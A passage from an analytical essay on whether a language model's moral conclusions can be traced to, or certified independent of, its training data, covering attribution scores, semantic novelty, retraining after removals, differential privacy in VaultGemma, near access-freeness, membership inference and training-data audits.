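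| Share of learned conclusions with low scores everywhere | Probability that a low-scoring conclusion was not learned |
|---|---|
| 65% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.25% | 95% |

So the result depends mostly on how often every document scores low for a moral conclusion that the model did learn, which nobody has measured. To measure it, an investigator would need a set of moral conclusions that a model is known to have learned, and would have to score the documents for each one with the same method, query and cut-off. If at least one document scored high for each of 59 conclusions, the investigator could be 95 per cent confident that every document scores low for fewer than 5 per cent of learned conclusions. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.25 per cent would take about 1,200 conclusions, each with at least one high-scoring document.

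Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a design that could supply such cases. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one half, unless that name was very common. If the first model knows the fact and the second doesn't, the removed sentences probably taught it, though they trained each model only once. For the 261 facts that passed this test, with every attribution method tested, at most 26 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves. Many of the others mentioned one half.

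These results can't replace the invented 65 per cent, because they concern facts and show which sentences ranked highest, not how often every sentence scored low. The test also excludes facts that the second model still got right without the removed sentences, though these most resemble a moral conclusion that no document states. The first model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough to test, and the second must still have got about 400 of those right. It may have guessed, used indirect evidence, or learned from sentences that the filter missed.

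Collecting enough cases would also take a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues spent about 5,700 GPU hours on retraining to check their attribution results. The 90 per cent in the example is even harder to measure, because that requires conclusions we know a model did not learn from its data.

### Measuring how far an answer is from the training text

Another way to look for new conclusions is to compare the model's answers directly with its training text. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the nearest text d in the training corpus C:

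novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))].

Here φ is an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. A close paraphrase of a training text has a novelty near zero even if the two share few words.

To apply this to whole pretraining corpora, Davydov and colleagues cut the text into passages of 512 tokens and retrieve the 100 passages nearest to each output. A second, more precise model then compares pieces of the output, from 50 to 500 tokens long, with those passages and keeps the highest similarity for each piece. Raw similarity depends on the length and subject of the text, so the last step divides each similarity by the median for human writing that isn't in the corpus. A calibrated score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training text as new human writing usually is,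 and a higher score means it is less novel.

Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with public pretraining data, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the SmolLM models continued a human text, they scored about 1. Without a text to continue, the models stayed closer to their training data, but this difference mostly shrank as their outputs got longer. Correct answers to math problems were closer to the training text than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are few ways to write a correct solution. The larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel outputs than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning on instructions generally made outputs more novel.

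They warn that nonsense also scores as novel, because nothing in the corpus resembles it, so they kept only correct answers in the question-answering tests. For open-ended text, they read 50 outputs from each of four models and removed up to 16 per cent as incoherent. Removing these didn't change the trends. They also say that a novel output may still be related to the training data, and that nobody should use the scores to claim where an output came from.

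In one example from Davydov and colleagues, a fine-tuned model was asked "How many people are in your family?" and explained that it was an AI and had no personal experiences. The answer scored 0.52, so it counts as novel. But they note that developers explicitly teach models such answers during fine-tuning, and the search covered only pretraining text. A moral conclusion that a model had learned from its raters could look new in the same way.

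Novelty and attribution can give different results because novelty is judged by comparing two texts, while attribution estimates how training on a text changed a particular model. A common belief may have low influence scores even though it has many close matches in the corpus. Conversely, a training text can change a model without resembling its output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference for an animal through sequences of numbers. When an image generator used the resulting model to interpret its prompts, it drew that animal more often, though no measure of similarity in meaning would connect the pictures with the numbers.

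*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* measured this disagreement for facts. It trained a finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Passages that TrackStar chose raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.54 for passages that an embedding model chose, but the embedding model was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. The comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because gradients predict the effect of this kind of small step, and it doesn't show which passages originally taught the model the fact.

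The novelty score also has a particular weakness when applied to moral conclusions. "A promise to an animal does not bind" shares its subject and almost all its words with its opposite, so an embedding could place the two sentences close together. A model's conclusion might then look unoriginal because the training data contains a sentence denying it.

### Is an inferred conclusion new?

Suppose the investigator knows exactly how the model reached its conclusion. The model learned from human writing that promises are binding because others rely on them, learned that dogs rely on people, and inferred that a promise to a dog is binding. People could still disagree about whether the conclusion is new.

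Those who say the conclusion isn't new can argue that the premises already contained it. Anyone who accepted both premises was committed to the conclusion, whether or not they had noticed. The model also inherits any mistake in the premises, so its conclusion can't serve as an independent check on what people believe.

Those who say the conclusion is new can reply that a conclusion may follow from premises for centuries before anyone draws it. Every theorem of geometry follows from its axioms, but proving one is still a discovery. Human philosophers also start from premises they learned from others, so a standard that excludes all inference from learned premises would exclude most human philosophy too. This view fits the distinction Davydov and colleagues draw between reproduction, where the content already exists in the corpus, and composition, where a coherent and correct output differs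 in meaning from any particular training text.

The comparison with geometry is weaker in ethics because getting from a dog's reliance to an obligation takes a moral judgment. If the model made that judgment itself, it did more than deduce. But it may have learned the judgment too, perhaps from its raters.

I think each side is right about a different question. The inference can be new, and it can give people a reason to change their minds. Suppose someone gives each of two premises a probability of 80 per cent, treats them as independent, and accepts that together they imply the conclusion. To be consistent, they must give the conclusion a probability of at least 64 per cent. If they had put it at 30 per cent, they must either raise that figure or become less confident in a premise. But the model's agreement gives them no further reason to believe the premises, because it learned those from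 people, so the new inference alone is not independent evidence for the conclusion.

### Where a conclusion came from and whether it is right

Even conclusive proof of where a conclusion came from would not show that it was right. A model that learned from thousands of documents that slavery is wrong has learned something true. If a fault in training made a model say that people must keep their promises only on weekdays, that view would be false even though no document was its source.

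An example from Davydov and colleagues shows that a more novel answer isn't necessarily more correct. The models were asked what happens if you swallow gum. The original SmolLM2 model's answer was that it isn't harmful. That answer scored 4.88, which means it was far closer to the training text than new human writing would be. The fine-tuned model's answer was that gum could block the digestive system and shouldn't be swallowed. It scored 0.51, so it was much more novel. The test counted both answers as correct, but the first better fits the reference answer, which is that gum passes through the digestive system.

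If a model merely repeats human opinion, its verdict adds no evidence, and a certificate could rule out that possibility. But independence from human opinion isn't enough to make a verdict evidence. A coin that lands on "binds" half the time is also independent, and it is just as likely to land that way if the conclusion is mistaken. To show that a model does better than the coin, someone would have to test its moral reasoning on questions with known answers, and people don't agree on the answers to the disputed questions where independent evidence would be most useful.

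## Can retraining or a formal guarantee rule a document out?

Attribution scores estimate what retraining would show, so an investigator who doubts a score can retrain the model to check it. Developers can also train in a way that prevents any single document from having a large effect on the result, or keep records that let outsiders check which documents they used. All three provide stronger evidence than a list of low scores, but each rules out something narrower than the claim that the model learned its moral conclusion from its data.

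### Removing documents and retraining

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the conclusion that a promise to an animal binds came from fifty essays on promises and reliance. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the set. The investigator lists the essays along with any copies, translations and long quotations, and decides in advance what result would count as the conclusion surviving.
2. Remove the set. As a control, they prepare a second corpus that lacks the same amount of randomly chosen text, because losing any text may change the model.
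3. Retrain with several random seeds. Each run starts from new random parameters and repeats every later stage of training. If the original model wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the investigator has to replace those too, since they could carry the conclusion over.
4. Test many wordings. The investigator asks each model about promises to dogs, horses and parrots, phrased in different ways, and records how often it concludes that the promise binds.

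The number of seeds limits how much the test can show. If three retrained models all reach the conclusion, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident only that more than 37 per cent of such runs would reach it. If ten out of ten reach it, that lower bound rises to 74 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes 59 out of 59.

If the retrained models still reach the conclusion, it did not depend on the fifty essays. The original model may still have learned it from them, while the retrained models learned it from something else. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", makes a similar point about requests to delete data. A model retrained without the deleted data may give the same answer because the remaining data also contains the information, and this doesn't mean that the deletion failed. So retraining can support the claim that a model would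 have reached the conclusion without these essays, but not that the actual model took nothing from them.

### Narrow and broad removals

Removing only the texts that state the conclusion leaves paraphrases and premises from which a model could infer it. But if researchers remove every text about promises and duties, the model loses the vocabulary it needs to reach any conclusion on the subject.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured the difference between narrow and broad removals for simple facts. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had been pretrained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with five possible answers for each. They repeated the Persian training on reduced versions of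 the text:

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention no tested subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0 per cent before any Persian training, which is roughly the baseline. The narrow removal eliminated only about a third of the gain from Persian training, and the broad removal about two thirds. Oji and colleagues suspect that after the narrow removal the model still learned from passages that name the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. Some of what survived the broad removal probably came from the English text. The random removal made no real difference, so the losses came from the content of the missing sentences,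 not their number.

They also tried replacing the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that still named it, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0 per cent. An investigator who replaces removed text with neutral text may therefore influence the model through the replacement.

Broad removal is more damaging for a moral conclusion than for a fact. A model that has never read about Einstein still knows what it means to die in a city. A model that has never read about promises, debts or trust may not understand the question. The four possible results therefore differ in value:

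| Removal | Retrained models still reach the conclusion | Retrained models no longer reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A leftover paraphrase or set of premises may have supplied it | The removed texts probably mattered, if the control models still reach it |
| Broad | Strong evidence that the conclusion does not depend on texts about promises | The models may have lost the concepts they needed |

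The investigator can learn more from the last result by asking the retrained models easier questions. If the models still judge that a promise to a colleague is binding, they have the concept of a promise, and the broad removal must have taken away something more specific to animals. If they can't define a promise, their failure to reach the conclusion about dogs is no evidence about where the original conclusion came from.

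### Sentences that come back after removal

Exact wording should be the easiest thing to remove from a corpus, because a program can search for it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a passage stops a model from producing it. They trained GPT-2-type models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

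When they deleted only exact matches, the new model could still complete about 40 per cent of the sequences word for word. They also tried deleting every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. This cut the figure to about 1 per cent but left only 69 per cent of the corpus. The dilemma therefore arises even for exact wording, where nobody has to decide what counts as a paraphrase.

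Liu and colleagues searched the remaining text for the sources of a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived, and found a near-duplicate of each. They found no sign of what they call "creative generalization". The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Given this result, an investigator who finds that a moral conclusion survives a narrow removal should first look for a leftover paraphrase, although the model may have worked the conclusion out. The evidence is limited because the search for near-duplicates covered only a handful of sequences, the models were small, and completing a memorised passage leaves little room for creativity. A stronger model might well infer a missing moral conclusion that a 2.8-billion-parameter model could not.

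In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered copies of recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen. In one version they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. Larger models generally did better on the same copies. A developer who wanted to cheat could therefore delete every sentence that states a conclusion, pass an inspection based on matching text, and still train a model to state that conclusion.

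*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that models trained without particular samples routinely produce outputs like them anyway. In such a case, the training data already excludes the relevant samples, and removing more data would only damage the model's legitimate abilities. Similarly, removing more documents does not always bring an investigator closer to finding a source for a moral conclusion. If no text supplied the conclusion, each wider removal takes away more premises until the model can no longer reason about the subject.

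Investigators can reduce the cost of retraining by running several experiments in a single pretraining run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did this with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. One of its experiments repeated the exact-removal test, removing 1,000 memorised sequences. Removing the sources of several moral conclusions at once would be riskier, because the conclusions may depend on the same premises. For example, the essays removed to test the promise conclusion might also have supported a conclusion about debts.

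### A limit on every document's influence

Differential privacy limits every document's influence before training starts, so nobody has to choose documents to remove or search for sources. It is a strong form of the algorithmic stability described earlier. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data is used in an analysis. Let T be a randomised training procedure that turns a dataset into a model. T is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if

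Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one document and every set S of possible models. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. S could be the set of models that conclude that a promise to an animal binds. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit, and δ allows a tiny additional difference.

If training is differentially private with ε = 2, and we ignore δ, adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any output by at most e², or about 7.4. If 10 per cent of models trained without a certain essay would reach the conclusion, then at most 74 per cent of models trained with it would.

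The limit is tighter for a conclusion that nearly every run reaches. If 99 per cent of models trained with the essay conclude that the promise binds, the share that do not could rise from 1 per cent to at most 7.4 per cent without the essay, so at least 92.6 per cent would still reach the conclusion. This guarantee covers one document and requires no retraining without it.

But a developer usually trains only one large model, and can learn little from it about what share of runs would reach the conclusion. If fewer than 0.68 per cent of runs without the essay reached it, fewer than 5 per cent of runs with the essay would. A developer who sees one model reach the conclusion can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that at least 0.68 per cent of runs without the essay would reach it too. The stronger certificate would require training many models.

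The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of documents grows. Each document can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so k documents can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). For ten documents and ε = 2, that is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Under that limit, ten essays could raise the probability of a conclusion from two in a billion to almost certainty. They may not have that effect, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. For the fifty essays on promises and reliance, the limit is too loose to be useful.

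Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how each training step combines the gradients. They compute a separate gradient for each example, shorten any that exceed a maximum length C, add them up, and add random noise proportional to C. An unusual example can then contribute no more than C to the sum, and the noise obscures much of that contribution. The model still learns a lesson that many examples share, because their contributions add up while the noise stays the same.

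### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in this way from the start of pretraining. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, and the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 times C. The largest possible push from a single sequence was less than twice the typical noise, but if every sequence in a step pushed the parameters the same way with maximum force, their combined push would be about 840,000 times the typical noise.

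The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or only part of a long one. Google sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. An essay that fills five sequences and appears once therefore has a limit of e¹⁰, about 22,000, instead of 7.4. If it appears seven times, the limit is e⁷⁰, a number with 31 digits. The guarantee of ε = 2 covers a whole essay only if the essay fits into one sequence and appears once.

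The differential privacy guarantee seems to work against copying. Google gave VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued them with the original text. Google detected no exact or approximate copies, though every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy produced some.

VaultGemma still learned a good deal from its data, as the report's benchmark results show:

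| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given | about 33 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text generated by the same three models and found a smaller gap. VaultGemma's average accuracy was 39.5 per cent on science topics and 43.2 per cent on AI topics, compared with 50.4 and 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 and 39.1 and 27.7 per cent for GPT-2.

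Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma lost the most on trivia and the least on social situations. One would expect this if a trivia answer depends on a few texts and social common sense is spread over millions. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in design and training, and because guessing earns a third of the marks on SIQA, the social test, which leaves less room for a gap. But if the pattern is real, differential privacy least restricts the kind of knowledge closest to morality.

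A model can therefore depend very little on any one text and still have learned what it knows from all of them. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) describes a proposed rule for when an algorithm must credit its inputs. Under this rule, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit any of them. The rule may suit disputes over a single work, but applying it to the whole training set would give a model sole credit for ideas it learned from people.

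The guarantee also covers only the stage of training in which the developer applied it. Later fine-tuning on unrelated examples would not weaken VaultGemma's limits on the influence of its pretraining text, but the fine-tuning examples and human ratings would have no such limits unless the developer used differential privacy again. A model could therefore learn its verdict on the promise from one rater, even if it met a strict guarantee for every web page.

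### Comparison with a model that never saw the document

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee about a model's outputs instead of its parameters. For each protected work c, they choose a "safe" model trained without access to c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work c, every prompt x and every output y,

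p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(y | x).

Under the strictest version of near access-freeness, a model p is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to give any particular reply. If k = 1 and p concludes in 90 per cent of its replies that the promise binds, p can meet this definition only if the safe model reaches that conclusion in at least 45 per cent of its replies.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues also give a method that needs only two models. They split the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train a model on each half, so one of the two models is always trained without a given work. They combine the models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each reply and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

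In an invented example, the model whose half of the data includes an essay on promises gives "binds" a probability of 0.9 and "does not bind" 0.1. The other model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The combined model takes the lower value for each verdict, 0.2 and 0.1, and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. It is therefore more than three times as likely to say "binds" as the model that never saw the essay, and it usually says "binds" where that model usually says "does not bind". The combined model still meets the definition, with k = 1.74.

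The definition works much better for long texts than for moral verdicts. A model that has never seen a particular poem has a tiny chance of writing it, and multiplying that chance by 2^k still leaves it tiny. A moral verdict may have only two likely values, so the safe model often has a substantial chance of giving either one. Vyas and colleagues argue that a few bits of leaked information are unlikely to infringe copyright, but one bit is enough to convey the whole verdict on the promise. They also note that copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, which is what someone tracing a moral conclusion is interested in.

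The method also depends on keeping each work out of one half. If both halves contain essays with the same argument, both models learn it, and neither is a safe comparison for that argument. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author to keep related ones together. For moral arguments, this brings back the problem of deciding which texts are related.

Cohen shows that near access-freeness can fail to prevent even copying. He proves that a method for achieving it, combined with a badly chosen training algorithm, can yield a model that reproduces a training text word for word when the user's prompt contains only the text's ideas. A user can also recover text through a fixed series of prompts, gaining a few bits from each reply, because the definition limits each reply separately. In the promise example, someone could ask about reliance, then animals, then obligations, and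 put together the essay's argument from answers that each stay within the limit. Cohen accepts that the definition may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

His alternative compares what a user would produce with the real model to what they would produce in a "clean room", where the model had no access to the work or to anything derived from it. He proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", which requires removing duplicates of copyrighted material. His definition handles quotations and adaptations more carefully, but applying it requires knowing which texts derive from which. This is already hard for novels, and moral arguments often circulate without any record of who first made them.

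An objection from copyright law also applies to retraining. Cohen quotes the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that copying a work still infringes even if you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, if a model learned an argument from one essay but would otherwise have learned it from another, a model retrained without the first essay would still learn the argument. That result doesn't show that the original model didn't use the first essay.

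### Testing whether a document was used at all

A document that was never in the training data cannot have contributed directly to a model's conclusion. People without the developer's records can try a membership inference test, which uses the model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a separate model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on other examples.

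Membership inference tests are poor at picking out exact documents. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often misclassify close neighbours of a training example as training examples themselves. The tests can show that a model memorised something about a group of similar items, but not which member of the group it trained on. An essay on promises could test positive because the model had trained on a similar essay.

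Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) identify a more basic problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Proving that a model trained on a text requires showing that the test would rarely come out positive if it had not. Measuring that error rate requires comparable models trained without the text, which outsiders can't produce. Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence whose error rate is known, such as canaries, which are special texts planted in the data. Suppose an author adds a random number to her essay before publishing it. A model that never trained on the essay would have a one in 1,000 chance of giving her number a higher probability than 999 others drawn in the same way.

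These methods can show that a document was used, but they give much weaker evidence that it was not, which is what a certificate has to show. Even if the result is negative, the developer may have trained on the essay after removing the number, or the model may have learned the argument without memorising the digits.

A cooperative developer can offer better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove to an auditor which data produced a model. The developer fixes the random choices and the order of the data in advance, then hands over the documents, the training code and checkpoints saved during training. The auditor reruns some segments of training and compares the results with the checkpoints. The auditor can also check whether each checkpoint fits the most recently used documents unusually well, since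 models temporarily memorise what they have just trained on. In the experiments, these checks could add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not provably secure, and that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false report that differs in only a few documents. If a developer hides one essay in one of 10,000 training segments and the auditor reruns 100 of them, the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of rerunning the segment that contains it. Even then, the essay's effect may be smaller than the differences that hardware causes between identical runs. The method is better suited to showing that a developer did not secretly train on a large body of text, such as a library of moral philosophy.

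The finished model may not settle the question either, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters. In the one-parameter example, training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 gives θ = 4, and so does training on 3, 4 and 5. Nobody who sees only θ can tell whether the 10 was used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that something similar is possible for neural networks. Each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore replace the batches that contain a document with others that produce almost the same steps, and present the result as a record of training without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can credibly claim to have left a document out only by submitting the training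 procedure itself to an audit.

This is mainly a worry about deliberate deception. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), if the data meet certain conditions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to be able to stand in for another. An honest developer's records are therefore very unlikely to fit the wrong data by accident. But a developer who wants to advertise a model's moral independence has a motive to forge the records. To make forgery harder, an auditor would need to fix the order of the data before training begins.
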